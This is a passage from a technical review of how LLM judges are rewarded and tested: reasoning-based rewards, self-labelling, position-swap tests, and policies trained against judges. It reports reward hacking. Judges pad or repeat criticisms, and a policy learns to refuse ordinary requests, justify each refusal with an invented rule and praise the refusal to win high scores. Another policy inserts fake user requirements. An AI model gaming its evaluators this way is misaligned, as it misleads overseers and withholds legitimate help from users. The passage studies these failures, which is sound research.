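Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar decline. They had judges list their reasons and measured the share of human experts' reasons that appeared in the lists. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. The judge earned nearly the same verdict reward as one also trained on reasons, so skipping careful checks barely reduced its reward.

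### Paying for the right reasons

All three groups designed rewards that compare the judge's reasons with reference reasons and give credit for good reasons only when the verdict is correct.

- RM-NLHF, the judge from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gets −1 for invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 + λP for a correct one. P is 1 if the critique is similar enough to the human one and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.
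- Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for the list of reasons by the correctness reward.
- R-Align pays 1 if the verdict is correct and a checking model accepts the reasons, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct with sound reasons, four are correct with unsound reasons, and two are wrong. The table gives GRPO advantages with λ set to 1. R-Align used Proximal Policy Optimization, so the last column shows how its reward would behave under GRPO.

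| Output | Rollouts | Correctness reward | RM-NLHF | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasons | 2 | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Right verdict, unsound reasons | 4 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

R-Align's condition discourages a poorly argued correct verdict as much as a wrong one. RM-NLHF's bonus keeps them apart.

Wang, Liu and colleagues score the list by average precision, which gives more credit for putting the important reasons first. At each matched reason, it takes the share of the judge's reasons so far that match a human one. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons. If the experts gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the judge's second and third match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29.

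Rewarding a judge only for its written reasoning doesn't work. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried it, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. RM-NLHF also did worse when the judge could receive the bonus for its reasoning despite a wrong verdict.

The effect of rewarding the reasoning on verdict accuracy varies widely. Compared with a correctness reward, multiplying the scores for reasons and verdict raised JudgeBench accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% with a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 75.7% to 82.0% with a 30-billion-parameter one. R-Align raised the larger judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.9 points but changed the smaller judge's by less than a point on every benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF, the paper reports an average of 64.8 over seven benchmarks, against 61.6 without the reasoning bonus. But the seven published scores average 63.4, so the gain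 is about 1.8 points rather than 3.2.

### Costs and new ways to cheat

Good reference reasons are hard to obtain, but the check is much less accurate without them. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested GPT-5 mini on them. It got 24 right when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 42 when it compared the core criticisms with those in a human critique. These comparisons, together with the model described next, lengthened a training step for the 7-billion-parameter judge from 156 to 289 seconds, or to 196 when the comparisons ran alongside sampling.

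Most preference datasets have no human critiques, so a second model was trained to predict the reward for those pairs and was updated as the judge's writing changed. In a test where only half the pairs had human critiques, this worked about as well as having critiques for all of them. Giving this reward only to the half with critiques was worse than not using it. R-Align used Gemini's critiques instead of human ones, with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker during training because Gemini cost too much.

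RM-NLHF's judge exploited the comparison with human criticisms in two ways. An early version measured how many of the human criticisms the judge mentioned, so the judge learned to produce a very large number of criticisms. The developers switched to F1, which also penalises criticisms that match no human criticism. In longer runs, the judge then began repeating itself.

A judge could get the bonus by repeating a criticism that matches one of the human's. Suppose the human made two criticisms and the judge makes three, one of which matches. A third of the judge's criticisms match and they cover half of the human's, so F1 is 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the judge states the matching criticism four times and the comparing model counts each one, two thirds match and F1 rises to 0.57. The developers told the comparing model to look for repeats first.

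Average precision has a different weakness, because an extra reason at the end of the judge's list never lowers the score and might match a human reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues let each human reason match only one of the judge's, so repeating a reason doesn't raise the score, but they didn't limit the list's length during training. They did fix the length in testing, so padding can't explain the measured improvement in the judge's reasons, from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3.

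Rewards for the written reasoning still give one number to the whole output, so the judge gets no direct guidance on how to choose and weigh its criteria. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies the same limitation in rewards for verdicts.

### SERL: one model that answers and judges

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B without any labels, both to answer open-ended requests and to judge its own answers. For each request, the model writes four answers, then compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is based on its share of wins. A judgment gets a reward of +1 if the answer it chose has a higher overall win rate than the one it rejected, −1 if lower, and 0 if they are equal.

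The table shows invented results for one request, leaving out SERL's adjustment for length.

| Answer | Wins against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |

Three of the four direct comparisons favoured B over A, but A has more wins overall, so those three judgments earn −1 and the one that favoured A earns +1. The reward therefore favours judgments that fit a single ranking, even when most judgments of a particular pair go the other way.

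Because the order of the answers is swapped, a judge that always picks the first one makes every answer win half its comparisons, and every judgment earns 0. When Ou and colleagues removed the swaps, the judge developed a preference for the second position. A judge that always picks the longer answer would still earn the full reward, as with other agreement rewards. SERL discourages this by counting only wins between answers of similar length and giving longer winners less credit, but the reduced credit may not reverse the ranking among those answers.

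The judge reward seems to help the model write better answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9% with the full method, but only to 54.5% without the judge reward. Ou and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy against preference labels, so the better answers are only indirect evidence of better judging.

### ConsistRM: training on the judge's own labels

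ConsistRM, a pairwise judge that Baidu published in April 2026, produces its own label for each pair. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, call this a pseudo-label and build it from current and past verdicts:

1. The judge samples eight outputs. A verdict for the first answer counts as −1 and one for the second as +1, and the program averages them.
2. The program also averages the pair's pseudo-labels from earlier in training.
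3. It adds the two averages. The new pseudo-label is +1 if the sum is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if the two cancel.

An output with invalid format earns −5. If the pseudo-label is 0, every valid output earns 0. Otherwise, a valid output earns +1 for matching the pseudo-label and −1 for contradicting it. A matching output earns another 0.1 if its critique is among the closest in meaning to the others, as measured by a separate embedding model.

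Suppose the two earlier pseudo-labels both favoured the second answer, so the past average is +1. Three current outputs choose the second answer and five choose the first, so the current average is −0.25. The sum is +0.75, so the pseudo-label still favours the second answer, even though most current outputs choose the first. If two of the three matching critiques earn the bonus, the rewards are as follows.

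| Verdict | Outputs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer, with bonus | 2 | 1.1 | +1.32 |
| Second answer, no bonus | 1 | 1.0 | +1.22 |
| First answer | 5 | −1.0 | −0.77 |

If one of the five also had a formatting fault, its −5 would shrink the penalty on the other four to −0.15.

The small critique bonus matters most when all eight outputs match the pseudo-label. If four get the bonus, GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 and the other four −1, so training pushes the judge towards its most typical critique. That critique may not be good, because vague remarks tend to resemble each other. In a published example about whether a national health insurance system is "top-down" or "bottom-up", the trained judge correctly rejected an answer that called Taiwan's system bottom-up. But it described that answer as accurate and missed its main flaw, which is that the features it lists,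 such as premiums and government-set payment rates, don't show a bottom-up approach.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels, reinforcement learning | 72.5 |
| Majority vote as the label | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM without current votes | 72.3 |
| ConsistRM without past pseudo-labels | 70.4 |

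ConsistRM scored a point higher than a judge trained on human labels, but the gain may have come from its critique bonus rather than from better labels. Without the bonus, it scored slightly below the judge trained on human labels, which apparently had no such bonus. Training on human labels with the bonus would have been a fairer comparison.

Without current votes, each new pseudo-label is an average of past ones and must repeat the first, so the judge trained on labels that stayed fixed from the start. It still gained 1.4 points over the untrained model. Without past pseudo-labels, the judge ended up below the untrained model, so stable labels seem to matter more than up-to-date ones.

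### Position bias in ConsistRM

The paper's best-known consistency result is a gain of 5.3 points for the smaller Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.4 with human labels. The gain is in position-consistent accuracy, averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench, rather than in consistency alone. Liang and colleagues also report single-order accuracy on RewardBench. The last two columns are estimates of what changed, based on the assumption that this accuracy would be about the same with the answers swapped.

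| Qwen3-4B on RewardBench | Single-order accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in exactly one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 78.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 | 12.5 |
| Human labels | 80.0 | 71.4 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| ConsistRM | 80.3 | 74.2 | 12.2 | 13.6 |

ConsistRM's verdicts depended on the order of the responses much less often, although its reward never compares the two orders. Training on its own majority may have strengthened the judge's preferences, making them harder to reverse by swapping the responses. Accuracy in a single order was almost the same as with human labels. The estimated share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose slightly, whereas training with human labels lowered it. This would be expected if ConsistRM's training had also strengthened some of the judge's mistaken preferences, but the two trained judges differ by about 65 pairs, too few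 to confirm this without figures from both orders.

### Do shared errors reinforce themselves?

Voting corrects mistakes that vary from one output to the next, but it can't correct a mistake that most outputs share. If each verdict on a pair is right 60% of the time, independently, a majority vote of eight is right 59% of the time, tied 23% and wrong 17%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 17% of the time and wrong 59%, and training then reinforces the wrong verdict.

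ConsistRM's reward cannot detect such an error. Its memory protects the judge from drifting into new mistakes, but it can also preserve early ones. If every earlier pseudo-label for a pair is wrong, even eight correct votes can only bring the sum to zero. The pair then gives no reward for that pass, and only a later pass can reverse the label. While the label remains wrong, training penalises each correct verdict.

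Liang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. Late in training, about 9.5% of the pseudo-labels differed from the human labels. When they removed those examples and retrained, the average went from 73.5 to 73.3, so the wrong labels apparently did little harm overall. The test doesn't show whether the judge became more confident in its errors. Checking that would require comparing its votes on the mislabelled pairs before and after training.

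The 9.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with how the researchers chose the training pairs. They used human labels to remove every pair that the model judged correctly eight times out of eight, so the method wasn't entirely label-free. The remaining pairs should be harder than average, yet the paper reports that 80% of pseudo-labels were correct at the start. Lai and colleagues measured only about 73% accuracy for Qwen3-8B on ordinary HelpSteer3 pairs. The reported label accuracy may come from a different set of pairs.

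Researchers have tested self-labelling more thoroughly on models that answer questions than on judges, and the results give reason for caution. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives a model towards its most likely answer, right or wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among a model's outputs rose much faster when it was trained with majority-vote labels than with true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training with majority voting stayed stable for only one combination of model and subject, a mathematics model trained on mathematics.

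The worst outcome of label-free training is a model that gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this to a change shared across problems, which grows more easily in larger training sets. A pairwise judge that failed this way would always choose the same position. ConsistRM trained on about 12,000 pairs without collapsing, possibly because of its fixed early labels. Researchers still disagree about when label-free training works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that it depends on whether the errors across a batch share a component. By that reasoning, scattered mislabels would largely cancel out, but a general preference for longer answers would not.

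One safeguard is to take the labels from a source that doesn't change as the judge trains. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained a judge that checks a text against several rules at once. Its reward was the probability that its overall judgment agreed with the judgments a frozen copy of the judge made on the individual rules. The trained judge kept using every possible judgment instead of collapsing to one. However, the labels still contain the frozen copy's original mistakes.

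The label can also come from a different version of the prompt, which *JURY-RL* (2026) describes as often improving stability. For a pairwise judge, the obvious version swaps the order of the two responses, which would expose position bias but not a preference for length.

Labels from other models can catch more mistakes than a model's own labels. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that training raised a model's score on the MATH-500 problems by 1.5 points when the reward was the model's own majority vote, by 4.5 when it was the consensus of other models, and by 5.5 when it was based on the true answers, though each figure comes from a single run. But different models also share some mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, with its reasoning suppressed. The share of answers it approved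 rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers the model had learned to produce.

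## Order-swap and policy-training tests of finished judges, 2025 to 2026

Developers usually publish results for their own judge, on benchmarks and prompts they chose. A few groups have compared judges released by other developers. Some swapped the order of the two answers being judged, and others used a judge's verdicts or scores as the reward for training a second model, called the policy.

### Rubric-ARM's swap tests

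In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four earlier judges with their own, Rubric-ARM, which consists of two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. One reads the request and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The other, a pairwise judge, checks two answers against each criterion and picks the better one.

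GRPO trains the judge and the rubric writer in turns. The judge's reward is the sum of a correctness term and a format term, which checks that the output covers every criterion and ends with a justified decision. The rubric writer's reward is 1 if the judge picks the better answer using its rubric, and 0 otherwise. The two answers in each training pair were in random order, but the reward never compares the judge's verdicts across orders.

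The swap test ran each judge on six sets of pairs in their original order, with every pair reversed, and in random order. The table gives accuracy in the original and reversed orders for two instruction-following sets, the instruction-following part of PPE and InfoBench. The last column gives the accuracy gap between those two orders, averaged over all six sets.

| Judge | Reward in training | PPE instruction following | InfoBench | Average gap |
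|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | Correct verdict | 29.6 / 75.8 | 62.3 / 74.2 | 22.0 |
| RM-R1-7B, from ordinary Qwen | Correct verdict | 54.8 / 50.4 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 4.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, from DeepSeek's distilled model | Correct verdict | 52.8 / 54.7 | 78.3 / 68.4 | 5.7 |
| Rubric-RM | None, fine-tuned on examples | 70.8 / 67.2 | 80.9 / 78.5 | 2.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | Correct verdict plus format | 71.8 / 71.0 | 86.1 / 87.9 | 1.2 |

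RRM-7B's accuracy on the PPE pairs averages about 53% over the two orders, barely better than guessing, and the order determines its verdict on at least 46% of the pairs. On ordinary chat pairs, its accuracy is about 78% and differs by only 8 points between the two orders. Position seems to affect verdicts most when the judge has little else to base them on.

As with J1's test figures, a biased judge can show almost no gap if the answers stand in random order. If the better answer comes first in a share f of the pairs, and the judge's accuracy is a₁ when it comes first and a₂ when it comes second, then

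gap = (2f − 1) × (a₁ − a₂)

RRM-7B's gap of 46.2 points on the PPE pairs is possible only if the better answer is in the same position in at least 73% of them. Given that imbalance, Rubric-ARM's gap of 0.8 points on the same pairs means that its accuracy differs by at most about 2 points depending on whether the better answer comes first or second, leaving aside sampling error.

Even so, the test can't establish that Rubric-ARM's verdicts stay the same when the order is swapped, because errors in opposite directions cancel. With accuracies of 71.8% and 71.0% in the two orders, Rubric-ARM could be right in both on anywhere from 42.8% to 71.0% of the pairs. Xu, Liu and colleagues don't report position-consistent accuracy or a flip rate, either of which would resolve this.

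The results are also noisy. Accuracy in random order should fall about halfway between the accuracies in the two fixed orders, but on one set RRM-7B scored 65.5 in random order and 53.8 and 64.7 in the fixed orders. The average gaps of Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM differ by far less than this discrepancy.

Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute much of Rubric-ARM's stability to the random order in training, but they didn't train a version without it. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge from largely the same team, was already nearly as stable without any reinforcement learning. The stability may come from the rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports gaps of 30.2 to 34.6 points between the two orders for prompted judges of images. Rubrics written with human guidance cut the gaps to between 8.9 and 10.3 points without any training of the judge, while rubrics written without guidance left them at 27.8 or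 more.

Removing the format term lowered Rubric-ARM's average accuracy over ten tests from 74.8 to 72.6. About three quarters of that drop came from one test of precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 25.6%. With a majority vote of five judgments, the difference on that test shrank to 2.4 points, so the format term seems to have helped more by making the judge's single judgments less erratic than by improving its assessment of the answers.

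These comparisons favor Rubric-ARM because four of the six swap tests measure instruction following, which suits a judge that works through a list of requirements. In a published example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent, and one answer discusses armed conflict without mentioning thumb wars. JudgeLRM preferred that answer, and RRM-7B gave a confused response with no verdict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion was that the answer must address thumb wars.

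### J4R's tests of JudgeLRM and RM-R1

Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared J4R with other judges on position-consistent accuracy. The first three columns show accuracy on PPE's code, mathematics and science questions, on JudgeBench, and on the harder ReasoningJudgeBench. The fourth is their average, and the last is consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench. The RM-R1 judges here are the versions that started from DeepSeek's distilled models.

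| Judge | PPE | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | Overall | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 31.37 | 33.71 | 11.87 | 25.65 | 54.28 |
| RM-R1-Distill-7B | 33.96 | 16.29 | 15.10 | 21.78 | 48.11 |
| RM-R1-Distill-14B | 47.80 | 46.86 | 43.70 | 46.12 | 65.54 |
| RM-R1-Distill-32B | 54.71 | 54.29 | 46.39 | 51.80 | 66.35 |
| J4R-7B | 49.14 | 56.86 | 45.04 | 50.35 | 80.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only prompted | 38.61 | 38.86 | 30.21 | 35.89 | 57.79 |

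Guessing would score 25% on this measure, so JudgeLRM-7B and RM-R1-Distill-7B did about as well as guessing overall and much worse on ReasoningJudgeBench. Bad judgment alone is unlikely to explain this. If every output had contained a readable verdict, their average single-order accuracy on that benchmark would be about 35% and 41%, and a judge choosing between two answers has to be systematically wrong to fall that far below 50%. Xu, Zhou and colleagues note that both models had systematic trouble with the output format, so their low scores reflect missing verdicts as well as wrong ones.

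JudgeLRM's reward included a format term and RM-R1's didn't, yet both 7-billion-parameter judges had trouble giving readable verdicts on unfamiliar questions. A format reward therefore doesn't guarantee readable verdicts, and the two larger RM-R1 judges had no such trouble without one. Nobody has tested JudgeLRM without its format term on these questions, so the term may still have helped. The trouble also varies with the test. RM-R1-Distill-7B was right in both orders on 55% of PPE's mathematics pairs but only 15% of its science pairs, and in Rubric-ARM's tests it scored 85% on ordinary chat.

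J4R and the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 were right in both orders on almost the same share of ReasoningJudgeBench, but RM-R1's average single-order accuracy works out to about 63% and J4R's to about 55%. RM-R1 more often picks the better answer in one order and the worse answer in the other, while J4R more often keeps its choice, right or wrong. RM-R1 also writes about 1,800 tokens per judgment on JudgeBench, compared with J4R's 270. Because RM-R1 is also larger, each of its judgments takes about 30 times as much compute as one of J4R's.

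### A swap test of video judges

In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained judges to compare two videos on colour and lighting, on physical realism and sharpness, and on camera work. AesRM-Base gives three verdicts without reasoning. Its reward is one point for each verdict that matches the experts' label, plus a weighted format term. AesRM-CoT also writes reasoning on 15 criteria. Its reward adds two terms, one for criterion scores that add up to its verdict and one for reasoning that resembles Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

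On the AesRM team's own benchmark, AesRM-Base reversed 16.4% of its preferences when the order of the two videos was swapped, AesRM-CoT reversed 21.1%, and UniRM, a general-purpose judge, reversed 29.9%. On GenAI-Bench, which records ordinary people's preferences, all three reversed between 10.4% and 10.8%. AesRM's advantage over UniRM therefore appeared only on pairs from the same expert-labelled collection as its training data.

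AesRM-CoT had the more elaborate reward and was slightly more accurate on the team's benchmark (69.4% against 68.9%), but it changed its verdict more often when the order was swapped. The extra reward terms may not be the cause, since the two versions also differ in that only one of them reasons in writing. An earlier training stage, which used no reinforcement learning, taught the model to recognise basics such as centred composition from labelled images and reduced position bias by a reported 6%.

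### Why released judges can't isolate the reward

Released judges differ in starting model, training data and prompt as well as in reward, and any of these other differences can matter more than the reward. RRM-7B and the distilled version of RM-R1-7B had the same reward and similar starting models, but their average gaps in Rubric-ARM's test were 22.0 and 5.7 points, so the reward formula alone doesn't explain why RRM-7B was so sensitive to order.

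Model size has a similarly large effect. With the reward unchanged, RM-R1-Distill's overall score in J4R's tests rose from 21.78 at 7 billion parameters to 51.80 at 32 billion. Much of that increase must have come from the format trouble disappearing, but accuracy also rose in Rubric-ARM's tests, from 59.4 to 74.0.

The program used to run a test can also change a judge's score by more than most of the reward changes that developers have measured. JudgeBench lists CompassJudger-7B, the judge from which J4R was trained, at 46.00%. Xu, Zhou and colleagues got 34.43% when they ran it with JudgeBench's own scripts and 45.71% with their own program. Their new prompt then raised the score to 49.14%. For the other judges in their table, they used official figures where these existed and otherwise ran each judge with its developers' prompt, so the judges didn't all receive the same prompt.

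A table of released judges still helps someone choose which one to use, but isolating the reward's effect requires training runs that differ only in the reward.

### Judges as the reward for another model

A judge's accuracy on stored pairs is a poor predictor of what happens when a policy trains against it, because the policy can move towards whatever the judge overrates. Xu, Liu and colleagues tried such training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. The judge compares each new answer with a reference answer from the same policy, once in each order. The new answer gets half a point per win, so it scores 0.5 if the verdict flips with the order.

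| Policy | IFEval, strict | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.9 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Trained with RM-R1 | 80.2 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| Trained with Rubric-ARM | 83.0 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

A program checks whether answers follow the instructions in IFEval, while a language model decides the comparisons in AlpacaEval. The policy trained with RM-R1 hardly improved on IFEval. It gained 19.7 points on AlpacaEval, but only 6.5 after adjusting for length, so it had probably learned to write longer answers. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM shows the same pattern on AlpacaEval, with gains of 22.7 points before the adjustment and 8.6 after, but it also improved on IFEval.

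A judge can also be unreliable at measuring the improvement of a policy it helped train. Han and colleagues used their judges to fine-tune a video generator. After they fine-tuned it with AesRM-CoT's rewards, AesRM-CoT rated the new videos above the old ones by a net 33.9% (wins minus losses). AesRM-Base, built from the same model and the same experts' labels, put the net gain for the same comparison at 1.4%, below the 3.7% it gave to ordinary fine-tuning without a judge. Human experts saw a noticeable improvement in about 45% of the videos.

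### Training against a gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied policy training in a more controlled setup. They treated the scores of one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. This "gold" judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. They then trained policies using rewards from the smaller judges, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

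Some of the small judges learned to output a score directly, by fine-tuning. Others learned to reason first. They imitated the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO on the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold score and ŝ is the judge's. An invalid score earned −1. An exact match earns 1, an error of one point earns 0.99, and an error of three points earns 0.89.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly fixed the format. After imitation, between 5% and 10% of outputs were faulty, for example because they never stopped. After GRPO, under 1% were. The advantage formula helps explain this, because one invalid output shrinks the differences in advantage between valid ones, as NVIDIA's large format penalty did. Suppose seven of eight rollouts miss the gold score by 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 points and the eighth is invalid. The invalid one gets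 an advantage of −2.65, the exact scores get +0.40 and the worst valid score gets +0.32. At the original fault rates, between a third and a little over half of all groups of eight would contain at least one invalid output.

The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 is agreement at chance level. The last column describes how the gold judge rated the policies at the end of training.

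| Judge | How it was trained | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Fine-tuning on scores | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | Fine-tuning on scores | 89.72 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO alone | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | 89.34 | High |

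Every policy eventually earned nearly the maximum score from the judge it trained with. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on stored answers didn't predict whether the gold judge would approve of the policies trained with that judge. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less than the 14-billion-parameter one did, but its policies ended with far higher gold scores. It agreed about as well as the larger judge trained with GRPO alone, whose policies ended with low gold scores.

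Among judges without reasoning, a larger model only delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty on the policy didn't prevent it. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, the policies scored worse with the gold judge.

### What the successful policies had learned

A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got its high gold scores by cheating. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify each refusal with an invented rule against that request, and add text that praised the refusal as correct. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this strategy consistently in the 100 or so outputs they read. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, and the gold judge accepted the made-up rule in its reasoning and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

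The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which fits a policy that had found a trick. The judge's prompt already warned against such tricks, because the researchers had seen similar ones in early trials. Adding warnings about this strategy didn't stop the policy from using it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's outputs over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This score ranked the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write, above Gemini 2.5. The policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark. Both judges that the trick worked on are 2025 models, and it may work less well on newer ones.

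The policies with low gold scores in the table had exploited weaknesses that their own judge had and the gold judge didn't. Those with high scores had probably exploited a weakness that the small judge picked up by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The reward didn't lead to better answers in either case. A user who saw only the gold scores would have mistaken the second failure for success, as the panel of judges in Zhou's experiment often did.

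Pairwise judging gave no protection. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid one. The judge matched the gold judge's choice on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for a version without reasoning. During policy training, each output's reward was its share of wins against the other outputs in its group. Scoring eight outputs separately takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28, and training took about six times as long.

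The resulting policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. It had learned to insert extra requirements that its own answer met and a rival's would not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. Training a judge further on the same correctness reward would be unlikely to fix this, because it rewards the judge for agreeing with the gold judge's labels, which are wrong for outputs that fool the gold judge.
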